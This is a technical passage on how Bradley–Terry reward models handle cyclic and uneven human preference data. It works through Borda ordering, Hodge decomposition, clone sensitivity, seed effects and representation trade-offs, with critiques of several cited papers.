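Any ranking of a loop has to reverse at least one majority preference, but it need not reverse two. The orders A, B, C and C, A, B each reverse a single 60% majority. The fit produces A, C, B, which reverses both 60% majorities, because the lopsided result between A and B gives A more wins and B fewer. This puts A's score above C's and B's score below it, and the narrow majorities for B over C and C over A are too small to offset the effect.

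On each link of the cycle, the model underpredicts the preferred response's win rate by the same amount, just over 20 percentage points. The errors must be equal when there are three responses and each pair is sampled equally. If the model predicts 20 points too few for A against B, it must predict 20 points too many for A against C to keep A's total right, and the same reasoning applies to B and C. In the symmetric cycle, the errors were also equal, at about 17 points per link.

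The fitted ranking A, C, B is correct as a summary of average performance, since A wins 65% of the time against a randomly chosen rival, C 50% and B 35%. It is a poor guide to direct choices, because a policy that maximizes these scores will produce A even though 60% of people would rather have C than A.

### Why the scores follow the Borda order

The fitted scores agree with the average win rates beyond this example too. A response's Borda score is the average probability that people prefer it to its rivals. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century Frenchman who proposed a voting rule based on the same quantity. In an election where every voter ranks all the candidates, a candidate's Borda count is the number of rivals ranked below that candidate, added up over all voters.

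Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that under certain conditions a Bradley–Terry reward model always ranks responses by their Borda scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* has a shorter proof, which starts from win-matching. With every pair sampled equally, the condition for response i is that Σ σ(r(i) − r(j)), summed over its rivals, equals its total win rate W(i). Add the term for a comparison of i with itself, which is σ(0) = ½, to both sides. The sum now runs over all the responses, and one can write it as

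f(t) = Σⱼ σ(t − r(j)), with f(r(i)) = W(i) + ½.

The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t, so a response with a higher W must have a higher r, and vice versa. Since W is the Borda score times the number of rivals, r and the Borda score put the responses in the same order.

The proof shows where each condition is needed:

- Annotators compare all pairs equally often. Otherwise f would differ between responses, and the sampling schedule can change the ranking.
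- The data are unlimited. With finite data and equal counts the theorem still holds, but for the observed win rates, which may not be in the same order as the true ones.
- Each response can receive any score, independently of the others. A neural network does not satisfy this, because its scores for similar responses depend on the same parameters.
- The loss has a finite minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee one by adding an optional penalty of (λ/2)r² for each score. The penalty adds a rising term λt to f, so the order stays the same.

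The theorem doesn't assume a cycle, and the Borda order can contradict a majority preference without one. The 60/60/90 example comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who built it from consistent annotators. Response A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the other 40%. Response B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average value and wins a majority against both B and C. But its Borda score is 0.60, while B's is 0.65 because 90% of people prefer B to C. The fitted model predicts a 54% chance that people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A.

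*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an even simpler case, in which five people choose a color. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three, a majority, rank blue first, then red, then green. Yet the Borda counts are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, and a fitted reward model would predict that red beats blue 58% of the time. If green were removed, blue would win 3 to 2. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a serious fault, because the color that comes last overall decides which of the other two ranks first.

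One argument for the Borda order is that it favors responses most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others reject, which may be what a developer of a general-purpose assistant wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that it matches the order of average value when annotators' opinions are spread around each response's average in the same way. Polarizing responses, such as A in their example, violate that assumption. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports the usual complaint from voting theory that the Borda rule favors bland options over distinctive ones.

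With majority labels instead of soft labels, the fit ranks responses by the number of pairwise contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the 60/60/90 example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so majority labels restore the majority order, though they worsen calibration as described earlier. In the 90/60/60 example, each response wins one contest, so majority labels give all three the same score, and the strong preference for A over B is lost.

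### Splitting preferences into scores and a cyclic remainder

The scores retain only win totals, so measuring how much of the data is cyclic requires the preferences themselves. Jiang and colleagues developed a method for this using the Hodge decomposition. They treat the items as points in a network and the preferences as flows along the lines between them. A flow can be a difference in win rates or, as here, the log-odds. The decomposition splits the flows into a part that comes from differences between scores and a remainder that only circulates.

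The scores, s, are those that make the sum of squared differences between margins and log-odds as small as possible. If y(i, j) is the log-odds of i over j, and every pair has equal weight, the minimum requires

Σⱼ [s(i) − s(j) − y(i, j)] = 0 for each i.

When the scores are centered on zero, this becomes s(i) = (1/n) Σⱼ y(i, j). Each score is the average of a response's log-odds against all n responses, counting its comparison with itself as zero.

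In the 90/60/60 example, A's score is (2.20 − 0.41)/3, or 0.60, while C gets 0 and B gets −0.60. The margin between A and B is then 1.19, which leaves a remainder of 1.00 on that link. The other two links have the same remainder, which is one third of the cycle sum of 3.01. The scored and cyclic parts are at right angles, so their squares add up to the squares of the original log-odds. The cyclic part makes up 58% of that total. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, and by that measure this ranking has poor reliability.

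The least-squares scores have the same order as the Bradley–Terry scores but are more spread out, with an A–B margin of 1.19 instead of 0.83. They differ because least squares matches each response's total log-odds, while the Bradley–Terry loss matches its total wins. The difference is negligible near an even split, where log-odds are close to 4(p − ½), but log-odds rise much faster for stronger preferences. Going from 90% to 99% adds only 9 percentage points to a win rate but more than doubles the log-odds, from 2.20 to 4.60.

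The contrast is clearest in datasets with identical win totals. Each row below adds a constant to all three links, which keeps the win totals at 1.3 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.7 for B.

| A over B | B over C | C over A | Cycle sum | Excess loss | Bradley–Terry A–B margin | Least-squares A–B margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 30% | −1.29 | 0.021 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 1.39 | 0.023 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
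| 90% | 60% | 60% | 3.01 | 0.095 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | infinite | 0.245 | 0.83 | infinite |

The majorities in the top row are consistent with the order A, C, B, while those in the bottom two rows form cycles. The Bradley–Terry scores are the same in every row, so only the excess loss and the cycle sum distinguish the datasets.

The two methods can even disagree about the order. Suppose 60% prefer B to A, 80% prefer B to C and 99% prefer A to C. B's win rates sum to 1.40 and A's to 1.39, so Bradley–Terry scores B higher. But least squares puts A well ahead, because A's near-certain win over C has such large log-odds. Jiang and colleagues point out that the least-squares scores return to the Borda order if one measures preferences by win-rate differences instead of log-odds.

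When there are many responses, the method also separates loops of three from longer loops that no trio accounts for. Jiang and colleagues suggest that if most of the cyclic part comes from trios of closely ranked items, the ranking is still reliable on a coarse scale. In their example, gourmets cannot agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. A reward model trained on similar preferences could reliably separate good responses from bad ones while its choice among the best few meant very little.

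The decomposition can be hard to apply to preference labels. A pair with a single label or a unanimous vote has infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to pull the estimated win rates towards one half or use win-rate differences instead. When there are few labels per pair, cycles that arise by chance will also inflate the remainder. If each prompt has only two responses, there are no cycles to measure.

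### What more data recovers

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that collecting more data does not correct these distortions. It splits the expected Bradley–Terry loss into a constant and a weighted average of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores can reproduce the true probabilities, the average divergence can fall to zero, and training with unlimited data recovers those probabilities. If not, training converges to the scores with the smallest average divergence. That smallest average is the excess loss, so the 0.095 nats in the 90/60/60 example would remain even with a billion labels.

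They tested this with simulated data, using 16 items as both prompts and responses and a small neural network to supply the true scores. One dataset followed the Bradley–Terry model. For the other, they shifted preferences by an equal amount on each link of up to 20 three-item loops per prompt. As in the table above, this left the best-fitting scores unchanged, but no set of scores could produce the new probabilities.

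As the number of training comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 on the ordinary data and from 0.25 to 0.07 on the cyclic data, so the cycles did not stop the model from learning its target scores. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the ordinary data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points on the cyclic data. More training data would not remove most of that remaining 6.6-point error, because even the exact target scores would give wrong probabilities for the cycles.

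The simulation is a favorable case because Pukdee and colleagues chose cycles that would leave the best-fitting scores unchanged. Cycles in real labels may not balance out this way. The 90/60/60 example has no true scores to compare against, so we can't tell how much of A's lead reflects quality and how much comes from the cycle.

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way to collect data that guarantees a good fit. If the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt come from two independent sources, the preference probabilities in the dataset always follow the Bradley–Terry model. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often it appears as chosen to how often it appears as rejected. A developer can collect such data by drawing chosen responses from a strong model and rejected ones from a weak model. But the guarantee comes from how the developer assigned the labels,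 so the scores describe the difference between the two models, and people's preferences among the responses could still be cyclic.

They suggest treating strong dependence between the two responses as a warning sign of a bad fit, for example when someone creates the chosen response by editing the rejected one. This is a weak test, because the model can fit well even when the responses are dependent. If a developer pairs only responses of similar length, the two responses will be dependent, but the Bradley–Terry model will still fit perfectly if people's preferences follow it. Checking the cycle sums directly is more informative when the dataset has enough repeated labels to estimate them.

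## Which response wins when the labels do not decide

When a preference cycle is perfectly symmetric, the best-fitting scores are equal and no response wins. In a trained model, one response almost always ends up slightly ahead, and a policy trained on the scores will favor it. The tie-breaking is arbitrary when something other than people's preferences settles the order. One can test for this by holding every preference probability fixed and changing something else, such as how often annotators compare each pair. If the ranking changes, the preferences did not determine it.

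### Extra labels on one pair

Suppose everyone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The dataset contains two labels for A over B and one for each of the other links. A then has two wins in three comparisons, C has one in two, and B has one in three. The scores again take the form x, 0 and −x for A, C and B, and win-matching for A requires

2σ(2x) + σ(x) = 2.

The solution is x ≈ 0.42, so the fitted scores are about 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B. A leads only because annotators compared A with B twice. If the repeated label had been B over C instead, B would have come first, and if it had been C over A, C would have come first.

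Repeating the same label widens the lead:

| Labels for A over B | Score of A | Score of C | Score of B | Predicted preference for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.24 | 0 | −1.24 | 78% |
| 100 | 2.34 | 0 | −2.34 | 91% |

In the last row the model predicts that 91% of people prefer A to C, when in fact everyone prefers C.

More data won't remove the effect if some pairs are still compared more often than others. In the Condorcet trio, where two thirds of people agree with each preference in the cycle, comparing A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs gives A a score of 0.13 and B a score of −0.13, even with unlimited labels.

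With enough labels, uneven sampling does not distort the learned scores if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, because the true scores fit every pair at once. If the model does not hold, extra labels on one pair make the scores fit that pair more closely and the others less closely.

How often each pair is compared can change a ranking even when the majority preferences form no cycle. In the 60/60/90 example, A wins a majority against both B and C, but equal sampling puts B first. Suppose annotators compare A with B n times as often as each other pair. A's wins are then proportional to 0.6n + 0.6, and B's to 0.4n + 0.9. These totals are equal at n = 1.5, which is also where the two scores cross. B ranks first when n is below 1.5 and A ranks first when it is above, although nobody's preferences have changed. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise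 Comparisons*, used different numbers of comparisons for different pairs to show that fitted models do not always follow the majority.

### A missing pair

Deleting both labels for A over B from the unanimous cycle leaves only the labels for B over C and C over A. The ranking B, C, A satisfies all of them, so A moves from first to last. Without the cycle, the margins can also grow without limit.

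The model also predicts a preference between A and B, the pair nobody compared, because B's margin over A is the sum of the other two margins. Once those margins reach 3 each, the model gives B a 99.8% chance of beating A. In the milder Condorcet trio, margins of 0.69 fit the two remaining links exactly, and the model predicts that 80% of people prefer B to A, when two thirds actually prefer A. This error can't be detected from the excess loss on the remaining labels, which is zero.

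Any of the three responses can win this way, so a developer who breaks a cycle by deleting one comparison is also choosing the winner. Deleting the comparison between A and B puts B first, deleting the one between B and C puts C first, and deleting the one between C and A puts A first.

Missing pairs are normal in preference data, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of responses. Some pipelines leave out most pairs on purpose. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) generates responses with a pool of 30 language models, then uses a selection rule to pick one pair for each prompt. Two of its rules favor pairs with a large expected gap in quality. Labeling only one pair per prompt reduces annotation, but it leaves any loop among the other responses undetected.

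### Near-copies of a response

The choice of candidate responses can also decide which response in a cycle scores highest. The three responses in the Condorcet trio are tied until we add B′, a near-copy of B that differs by a synonym. People split evenly between B and B′, and their other preferences stay the same. If annotators compare all six pairs equally often, A's win rates against its three rivals add up to 1.67, because A usually beats both B and B′. The total is 1.50 each for B and B′, and 1.33 for C. The fitted scores are about 0.17 for A, 0 for B and B′, and −0.17 for C.

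Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard regularized fit is vulnerable to near-copies of answers. In a case study on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris", with language models as annotators and neural networks as reward models, adding near-copies to the data changed which topic had the highest reward. They point out that near-copies can enter a dataset by accident, since language models often produce similar answers, or be added by someone who wants to manipulate the result.

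Their remedy is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In the four-response example, giving B and B′ half weight each restores the tie. The method needs a measure of similarity, such as the distance between two responses' embeddings (the vectors that represent their text). The original cycle still has no winner, so some other accident can still determine which response scores highest.

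### Learned features and random seeds

So far each response has had its own free score. A network instead computes scores from features it has learned across the whole dataset, and these matter most where the labels on a prompt are balanced. The loss on one label is

−ln σ(m) = ln(e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2)) − m/2.

Around a loop with one label per link, the margins sum to zero, so the −m/2 terms cancel. The remaining terms depend only on the absolute value of each margin. The labels therefore pull the three scores together without favoring any order, and a small influence from outside these labels can determine the order.

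The annotator from the first section trades accuracy against brevity. Response A is the shortest and has the most errors, while C is the longest and has the fewest. The annotator's own labels don't support scoring either one highest, but the network will tend to score C highest if annotators on other prompts usually chose longer responses, and A highest if they usually chose shorter ones.

Checking cycle sums would not reveal such a habit, because a constant bonus per word cancels out around a loop. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about annotators who overlook some differences and fall back on defaults, such as familiar formats or concise answers. Bradley–Terry scores can represent a consistent default perfectly, but the default still reverses the label on a pair whenever it outweighs the differences the annotator noticed.

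The random seed, which sets the score head's starting weights and the order of the training examples, may also break ties. When each response has its own free score and there are enough comparisons, the loss has one minimum, so the seed doesn't affect the final ranking. Neural networks don't have this guarantee, and developers usually stop training early.

In ActiveUltraFeedback's stability tests, five reward models trained from different seeds had similar average scores on RewardBench 2, with a standard deviation of 0.011 against an average gain of 0.298 over the base model. On the Ties section, which tests how models handle similar answers, the standard deviation was 0.072, at least twice that of any other section. It fell to 0.008 across five runs with the same seed, so most of the spread came from the seed rather than hardware noise.

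*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured how often reward models pick the same best response. The study pretrained five copies of a T5 language model from different seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times. On summarization and helpfulness data, the 25 reward models at each size had nearly the same accuracy, with standard deviations below one percentage point. Yet when two models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Two models choosing at random would disagree 94% of the time, so the scores contained shared information, but often not enough to identify one winner. The disagreement persisted in the larger models, though the largest had only 3 billion parameters.

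Neither experiment isolated preference cycles, but both show that seeds affect close calls, and a balanced cycle is an extreme close call. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten score heads trained on the same data gave different rewards to identical responses. This is weaker evidence because raw scores can differ by a constant without changing any ranking, so the heads might still choose the same winners.

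Averaging several reward models reduces the influence of any one seed, but it cannot remove a tie-breaker that all the models share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their averaged models still rewarded overlong summaries and formulaic answer formats, because every model in the average had learned the same bias.

### Training on nothing but cycles

In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested scalar reward models on data made entirely of cycles. They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset with several responses per prompt, each rated for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for groups of responses that form a loop when the rating criterion changes between links. In one example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty.

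This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 instances, each using three of the four criteria. Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma-2B-it, a model with 2 billion parameters, for 50 passes through each dataset. One version used the Bradley–Terry loss. The other was their General Preference Model, which gives each response a vector instead of a single number and can represent cycles.

| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley–Terry accuracy | General Preference Model accuracy |
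|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues write that a Bradley–Terry model behaves "like a random guess" on cyclic preferences. That describes the third dataset but not the other three. A strict ranking of a three-response cycle cannot get all three links right. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB each get two links right, and the other three orders get one. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 66.7%, and a randomly chosen ranking averages 50%. If the test covered each link equally, a result near 62% means that the model ranked 85% to 89% of the cycles in one of the three better orders.

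The reason the model did so well is less clear. Negating every score leaves the loss on a complete cycle unchanged, so a ranking with two correct links has the same loss as its reverse, which has only one. This remains true when a network shares features across prompts, because reversing the sign of the score head reverses every margin. If training covered every link equally, the extra accuracy probably came from the order of the labels during training. Otherwise, some links may have been missing or more frequent, as in the examples with A, B and C.

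Zhang and colleagues say that they measured test accuracy on the training dataset but with different comparison pairs. This does not make clear whether the General Preference Model predicted new cyclic labels or stored ones it had already seen. If they had trained on two links of each cycle and tested on the third, the scalar model's accuracy would have been close to zero, because a scalar model that learns A over B and B over C ranks A above C and gets the test link wrong. Its reported accuracy of 62% does not fit that design. If the test pairs overlapped with the training pairs, the General Preference Model's 100% shows that it can store cyclic labels, but not that it can predict new ones.

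The cycles are also artificial. In the illustration, honesty alone gives the consistent ranking C, A, B, and the cycle appears only because the middle comparison uses helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues present some UltraFeedback examples as cycles that arise without a change of criterion, but a few examples do not show how common such cycles are. The experiment confirms the limit on what scalar scores can represent, but it does not measure how much accuracy real reward models lose to cycles.

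### One label for every pair

Some of these failures disappear under a particular labelling scheme. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) assume that each pair of distinct responses to a prompt gets a label from exactly one annotator. Different annotators may label different pairs, and the labels may contain cycles. They prove that if the labels form a consistent ranking, the fitted scores reproduce it. If one response beats every other, it gets the highest score even when the rest form a cycle.

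This is because each of the n responses takes part in n − 1 comparisons, and responses with more wins get higher scores. A response that beats all the others has n − 1 wins, which no other response can match. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the totals fall from n − 1 to 0 in the order of that ranking. The condition that each pair has exactly one label excludes both of the opening examples, since one has two labels on the same pair and the other has a pair with no label.

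Xiao and colleagues argue that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice, because developers rarely pay for more than one label per comparison. But the "majority" on each pair is then a single person, so the scores may not follow the population's preferences even though the theorem guarantees that they follow the labels. If we draw one label for each pair in the 60/60/90 example, A beats both rivals in 36% of datasets, and B does so in another 36%. The labels match the full majority order in only 32% of datasets and form a loop in 24%.

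Pooling across prompts weakens the guarantee further. If a network treats many similar prompts alike, their single labels act like repeated labels on the same three responses. The combined data then approach the 60%, 60% and 90% preferences, and the fit ranks B first again.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of labelling costs. They recommend majority labels for developers who collect several labels per pair. Majority labels still leave a symmetric cycle tied, so the sampling schedule, the learned features or the seed can still decide which response wins.

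### Changing the weights of comparisons

A developer can also correct for an uneven schedule by reweighting the labels after collecting them. In the opening example, giving each A–B label half weight makes the three pairs count equally and restores the tie. However, reweighting cannot supply labels for a pair that was never compared, and a network's scores depend on more than the number of labels per pair.

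Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) study this second problem in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. They represent each response as a vector of features. A voter can be a person or a written principle such as helpfulness, and a voter's value for a response is a weighted sum of its features. In the basic case, the reward model's score is also a weighted sum of the features. They ask whether the fitted model satisfies Pareto optimality, which requires it to score one response above another whenever every voter prefers the first.

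It can fail even with one voter if the developer limits the size of the reward model's weights. In an example based on theirs, A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.01, 0.01). The voter gives the first feature a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 1, so A is worth 0.1, C is worth 0.009 and B is worth 0. A differs from the others by about one unit on the first feature, while B and C barely differ, so the comparisons with A dominate the fit. Training therefore puts nearly all of the limited weight on the first feature, and the reward model scores C just below B even though the voter prefers C. With several voters, it can fail without an explicit limit, because their disagreements keep the weights finite, much as contradictory labels keep a margin finite.

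In this case, the order of B and C depends on how far apart the compared responses lie in feature space, and this tie-breaker overrides a unanimous preference. A more flexible reward model does not necessarily fix the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the parameters. They build each counterexample for a given model size, so the result does not show that large reward models fail in this way on ordinary data.

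Hollender and Kraiczy recover Pareto optimality for linear rewards when the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Even then, the scores can contradict a majority ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy offer the result as a reason to study data curation and reweighting. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits them with showing that reweighting can enforce both Pareto optimality and agreement with majority rankings, which is more than their theorem proves. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) notes that their approach requires control over how comparisons are sampled. A developer with a finished dataset can reweight the comparisons, but reweighting cannot add directions that annotators never compared.

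## How the model's internal representation hides or exposes contradictions

In most preference datasets, annotators compare each response with only one other response, and only once. If every response had its own independent score, as in most of the calculations so far, such data would contain no contradictory labels or cycles. Those calculations therefore don't transfer directly to a neural network, where labels conflict because responses share features.

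Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show how sparse preference datasets are. Estimating a separate score for each of N items takes at least on the order of N ln N random comparisons. Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models, easily exceeds this with 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, but a typical preference dataset has only about N/2 comparisons for N responses. Developers can still use the Bradley–Terry model because the network predicts scores from features, so a label on one prompt also changes the scores of similar responses to other prompts.

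### Conflicts between labels on different prompts

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training step affects responses outside the training pair. Write h(A) for the network's hidden state at the end of response A, and suppose that training changes only the score head. After a step on a label that prefers A to B, the score of any other response X changes by

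η [1 − σ(m)] h(X) · [h(A) − h(B)],

where η is the learning rate and m is the margin of A over B. The factor 1 − σ(m) is the strength of the label's push, as in the first section. Subtracting the same expression for a response Y gives the change in the margin of X over Y:

η [1 − σ(m)] [h(X) − h(Y)] · [h(A) − h(B)].

Two preference labels reinforce each other when their difference vectors (the hidden state of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one) point in similar directions, and conflict when the vectors point in opposite directions. If the vectors are perpendicular, training on one label doesn't change the reward margin for the other. Razin and colleagues also trained whole networks of up to 8 billion parameters, and the results matched their predictions from fixed hidden states.

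Suppose annotators choose the shorter answer to a coding question and the longer answer to a history question. If the features record only length, the two labels act like contradictory labels on a single pair. Adding a feature for the topic does not help a linear score head, because both answers to a prompt have the same topic and the feature cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. To fit both labels, the network needs a feature that combines topic and length, such as length on coding questions.

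HH-RLHF has this structure on a large scale. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) explains that pairs in the dataset's helpful subset were judged only on helpfulness, and pairs in its harmless subset only on harmlessness. A detailed answer may win in the first subset and lose in the second. The type of prompt fully determines the criterion, so a network can fit both subsets if its features combine prompt type with response content. Otherwise the labels conflict, even if annotators never disagreed about the same pair.

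Labels on three different prompts can also act like a preference cycle. If their difference vectors add up to zero, so do their margins, whatever the score head's weights. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives the general condition. A linear score head can order every labelled pair correctly unless some combination of the difference vectors, with nonnegative coefficients that are not all zero, adds up to zero.

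Consistent preferences can look contradictory to a reward model that is linear in its features. Suppose the only feature is length, three responses have lengths 1, 2 and 3, and an annotator likes the middle one best. The preferred length minus the rejected length is +1 for the label 2 over 1 and −1 for the label 2 over 3. No linear function of length ranks the middle response first, so the two labels conflict in the fit as contradictory labels would. Adding squared length as a second feature lets the model fit both.

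### When disagreement reverses a unanimous preference

In the earlier example, a limit on the reward model's weights caused it to reverse a unanimous preference. Disagreement about other responses can also cause such a reversal. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two features. Response A has features (2, 1), B has (1, 1) and C has (0, 0). Suppose two thirds of annotators value the sum of the features and rank the responses A, B, C. The rest care only about having less of the first feature and rank them C, B, A.

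The best-fitting scores are about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The score head produces them by giving the first feature a weight of 0.47 and the second a weight of zero. If we then add a near-copy of each response, with the copy of C at (−0.01, 0.02), both groups prefer that copy to C because it has a higher sum and less of the first feature. But copies this close to the originals barely change the weights, so the model scores the copy of C below C.

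This could not happen if the model could score each response independently and every pair were compared equally often, because a response that everyone ranks above another also wins more comparisons in total.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* measured such reversals on real text. In the source experiment, each person in a group of five ranked four AI-written statements on a question. For samples of 500 questions, the researchers converted the statements into 768-number embeddings and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model. The model reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. No two questions shared a statement, so the unanimous reversals came from the shared embedding features.

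A second method, which directly penalized reversed pairs, cut these figures to 0.4% and 1.7% with the same embeddings. The embeddings could therefore support nearly the right order, and most of the reversals came from how the Bradley–Terry loss weighs pairs against each other. Some of the majority reversals would occur even if the scores were not constrained by the embeddings, because unconstrained scores follow total wins.

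### Splitting the excess loss

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart separate what a representation cannot distinguish from what scores cannot express. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer one response to another. Let q be the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the model, meaning that the representation maps their first responses to one point and their second responses to another. The excess loss is then exactly

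average KL(p ‖ q) + average KL(q ‖ σ(margin)).

The first term, the embedding loss, measures the information lost when different responses get the same representation. The second term, the agreement cost, measures how far the scores are from reproducing the preferences that the representation preserves. The split is exact because pairs with the same representation must have the same margin, so their scores can respond only to their average preference.

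Their example uses the Condorcet trio's preferences, with two thirds of people agreeing on each link, and gives the responses binary features: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (1, 1). A coarse representation that keeps only the first feature cannot distinguish A from C, so the two must tie. It also hides the rest of the cycle, because B loses to A as often as it beats C, which makes its average win rate against them one half.

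A fine representation that keeps both features distinguishes all three responses and exposes the cycle, with its cycle sum of 3 ln 2, or 2.08. The best scores are equal under both representations, and the excess loss per comparison between different responses is also the same:

| Representation | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
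| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that a richer representation reduces the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost, so an intermediate size may be best. The table gives a reason to doubt this conclusion. If the finer representation keeps every distinction the coarser one makes, and the score head can give each distinct point any score, the finer model can always copy the coarser model's scores. Refinement may move loss from the table's first column to its second, but it cannot raise the lowest achievable total.

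A finer representation can also remove a cycle. Suppose everyone agrees on a quality ranking of nine responses, from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), but the representation distinguishes only three groups: {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. If we draw a random member from each group, the first group beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The coarse representation therefore produces a cycle from a unanimous ranking. Distinguishing all nine responses eliminates both the cycle and the embedding loss.

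### A lower bound from cycle sums

Dong and colleagues prove that cycles visible to the representation impose a minimum agreement cost. Write S for the cycle sum of three responses, calculated from the averaged preferences q, and κ for the smallest value of q(1 − q) among the three links. Then

agreement cost ≥ (1/18) × average of κS²,

where the average is over prompts and over three independently drawn responses.

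The bound is easier to interpret when written as ½κ(S/3)². The margins around a loop add up to zero, so they must miss the log-odds by a total of S. The sum of squared errors is smallest when this total is spread evenly, with each margin off by S/3. The factor ½κ converts squared errors in the margins into loss. It comes from the curvature of the loss, which is q(1 − q) where the margin equals the log-odds.

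This curvature is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90% preference. The weight κ therefore discounts cycles that contain a lopsided link. Dong and colleagues say the opposite, that it discounts cycles with a link near 50/50.

In the Condorcet example, κ is 2/9 and S is 2.08, which gives a bound of 0.012. The actual drop in agreement is 0.038 when the average, like the bound, includes pairs in which the same response is drawn twice. Much of the gap comes from these repeats, which are common with three responses and rare with many.

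The theorem requires the model's predicted probability for each pair to lie between q and 1 − q, so no margin can be larger in size than the log-odds of q. The proof needs this condition because the loss becomes less curved as margins grow. Dong and colleagues call the condition mild, but ordinary fits can violate it. In the earlier 60/60/90 example, 60% of people prefer A to C, so the prediction should lie between 40% and 60%, but the Bradley–Terry fit predicts 74%. Reward models that make confident predictions on pairs that divide people would also violate the condition.

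The bound also counts only cycles among responses to the same prompt. If preferences about length differ between coding and history questions, a shared score head can fail to fit the labels even though every cycle sum within a prompt is zero. The exact split includes this failure in the agreement cost, but the lower bound does not. Most labels in real datasets interact across prompts, through the shared head, so the bound may miss most of the conflict.

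### Experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues first tested their theory on synthetic preferences for a single prompt. They simulated several types of annotator, each consistent apart from random noise. All types shared part of a ranking, but each had its own preferences among classes of items, so pooling the types could produce cycles. The representation gave each item a binary code. They varied the representation's dimension by changing how many of the code's first digits they kept, and items with the same shortened code had to share a score.

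They then used three real datasets. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, and a joke won a comparison if a person rated it higher. Sushi contains human rankings of types of sushi, which they converted into win rates for each pair. MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers in multi-turn conversations. They represented the text with two pretrained sentence encoders and again fitted one score per group of items that the representation didn't separate.

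As the dimension increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, although Dong and colleagues say only that it "may be" lowest there for MT-Bench.

If the larger representations kept all the distinctions made by the smaller ones, as the theory assumes, a perfect fit could not produce this pattern. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation because the loss was measured on the full datasets, with no data held out. The cause is probably the way the scores were fitted, which was gradient descent with shrinking steps. Finer representations have more scores to fit, so the fits at high dimensions may have stopped further from their minimum. A developer might still do better with a smaller representation, since imperfect optimization and overfitting are normal in practice, but those problems are separate from exposing more cycles.

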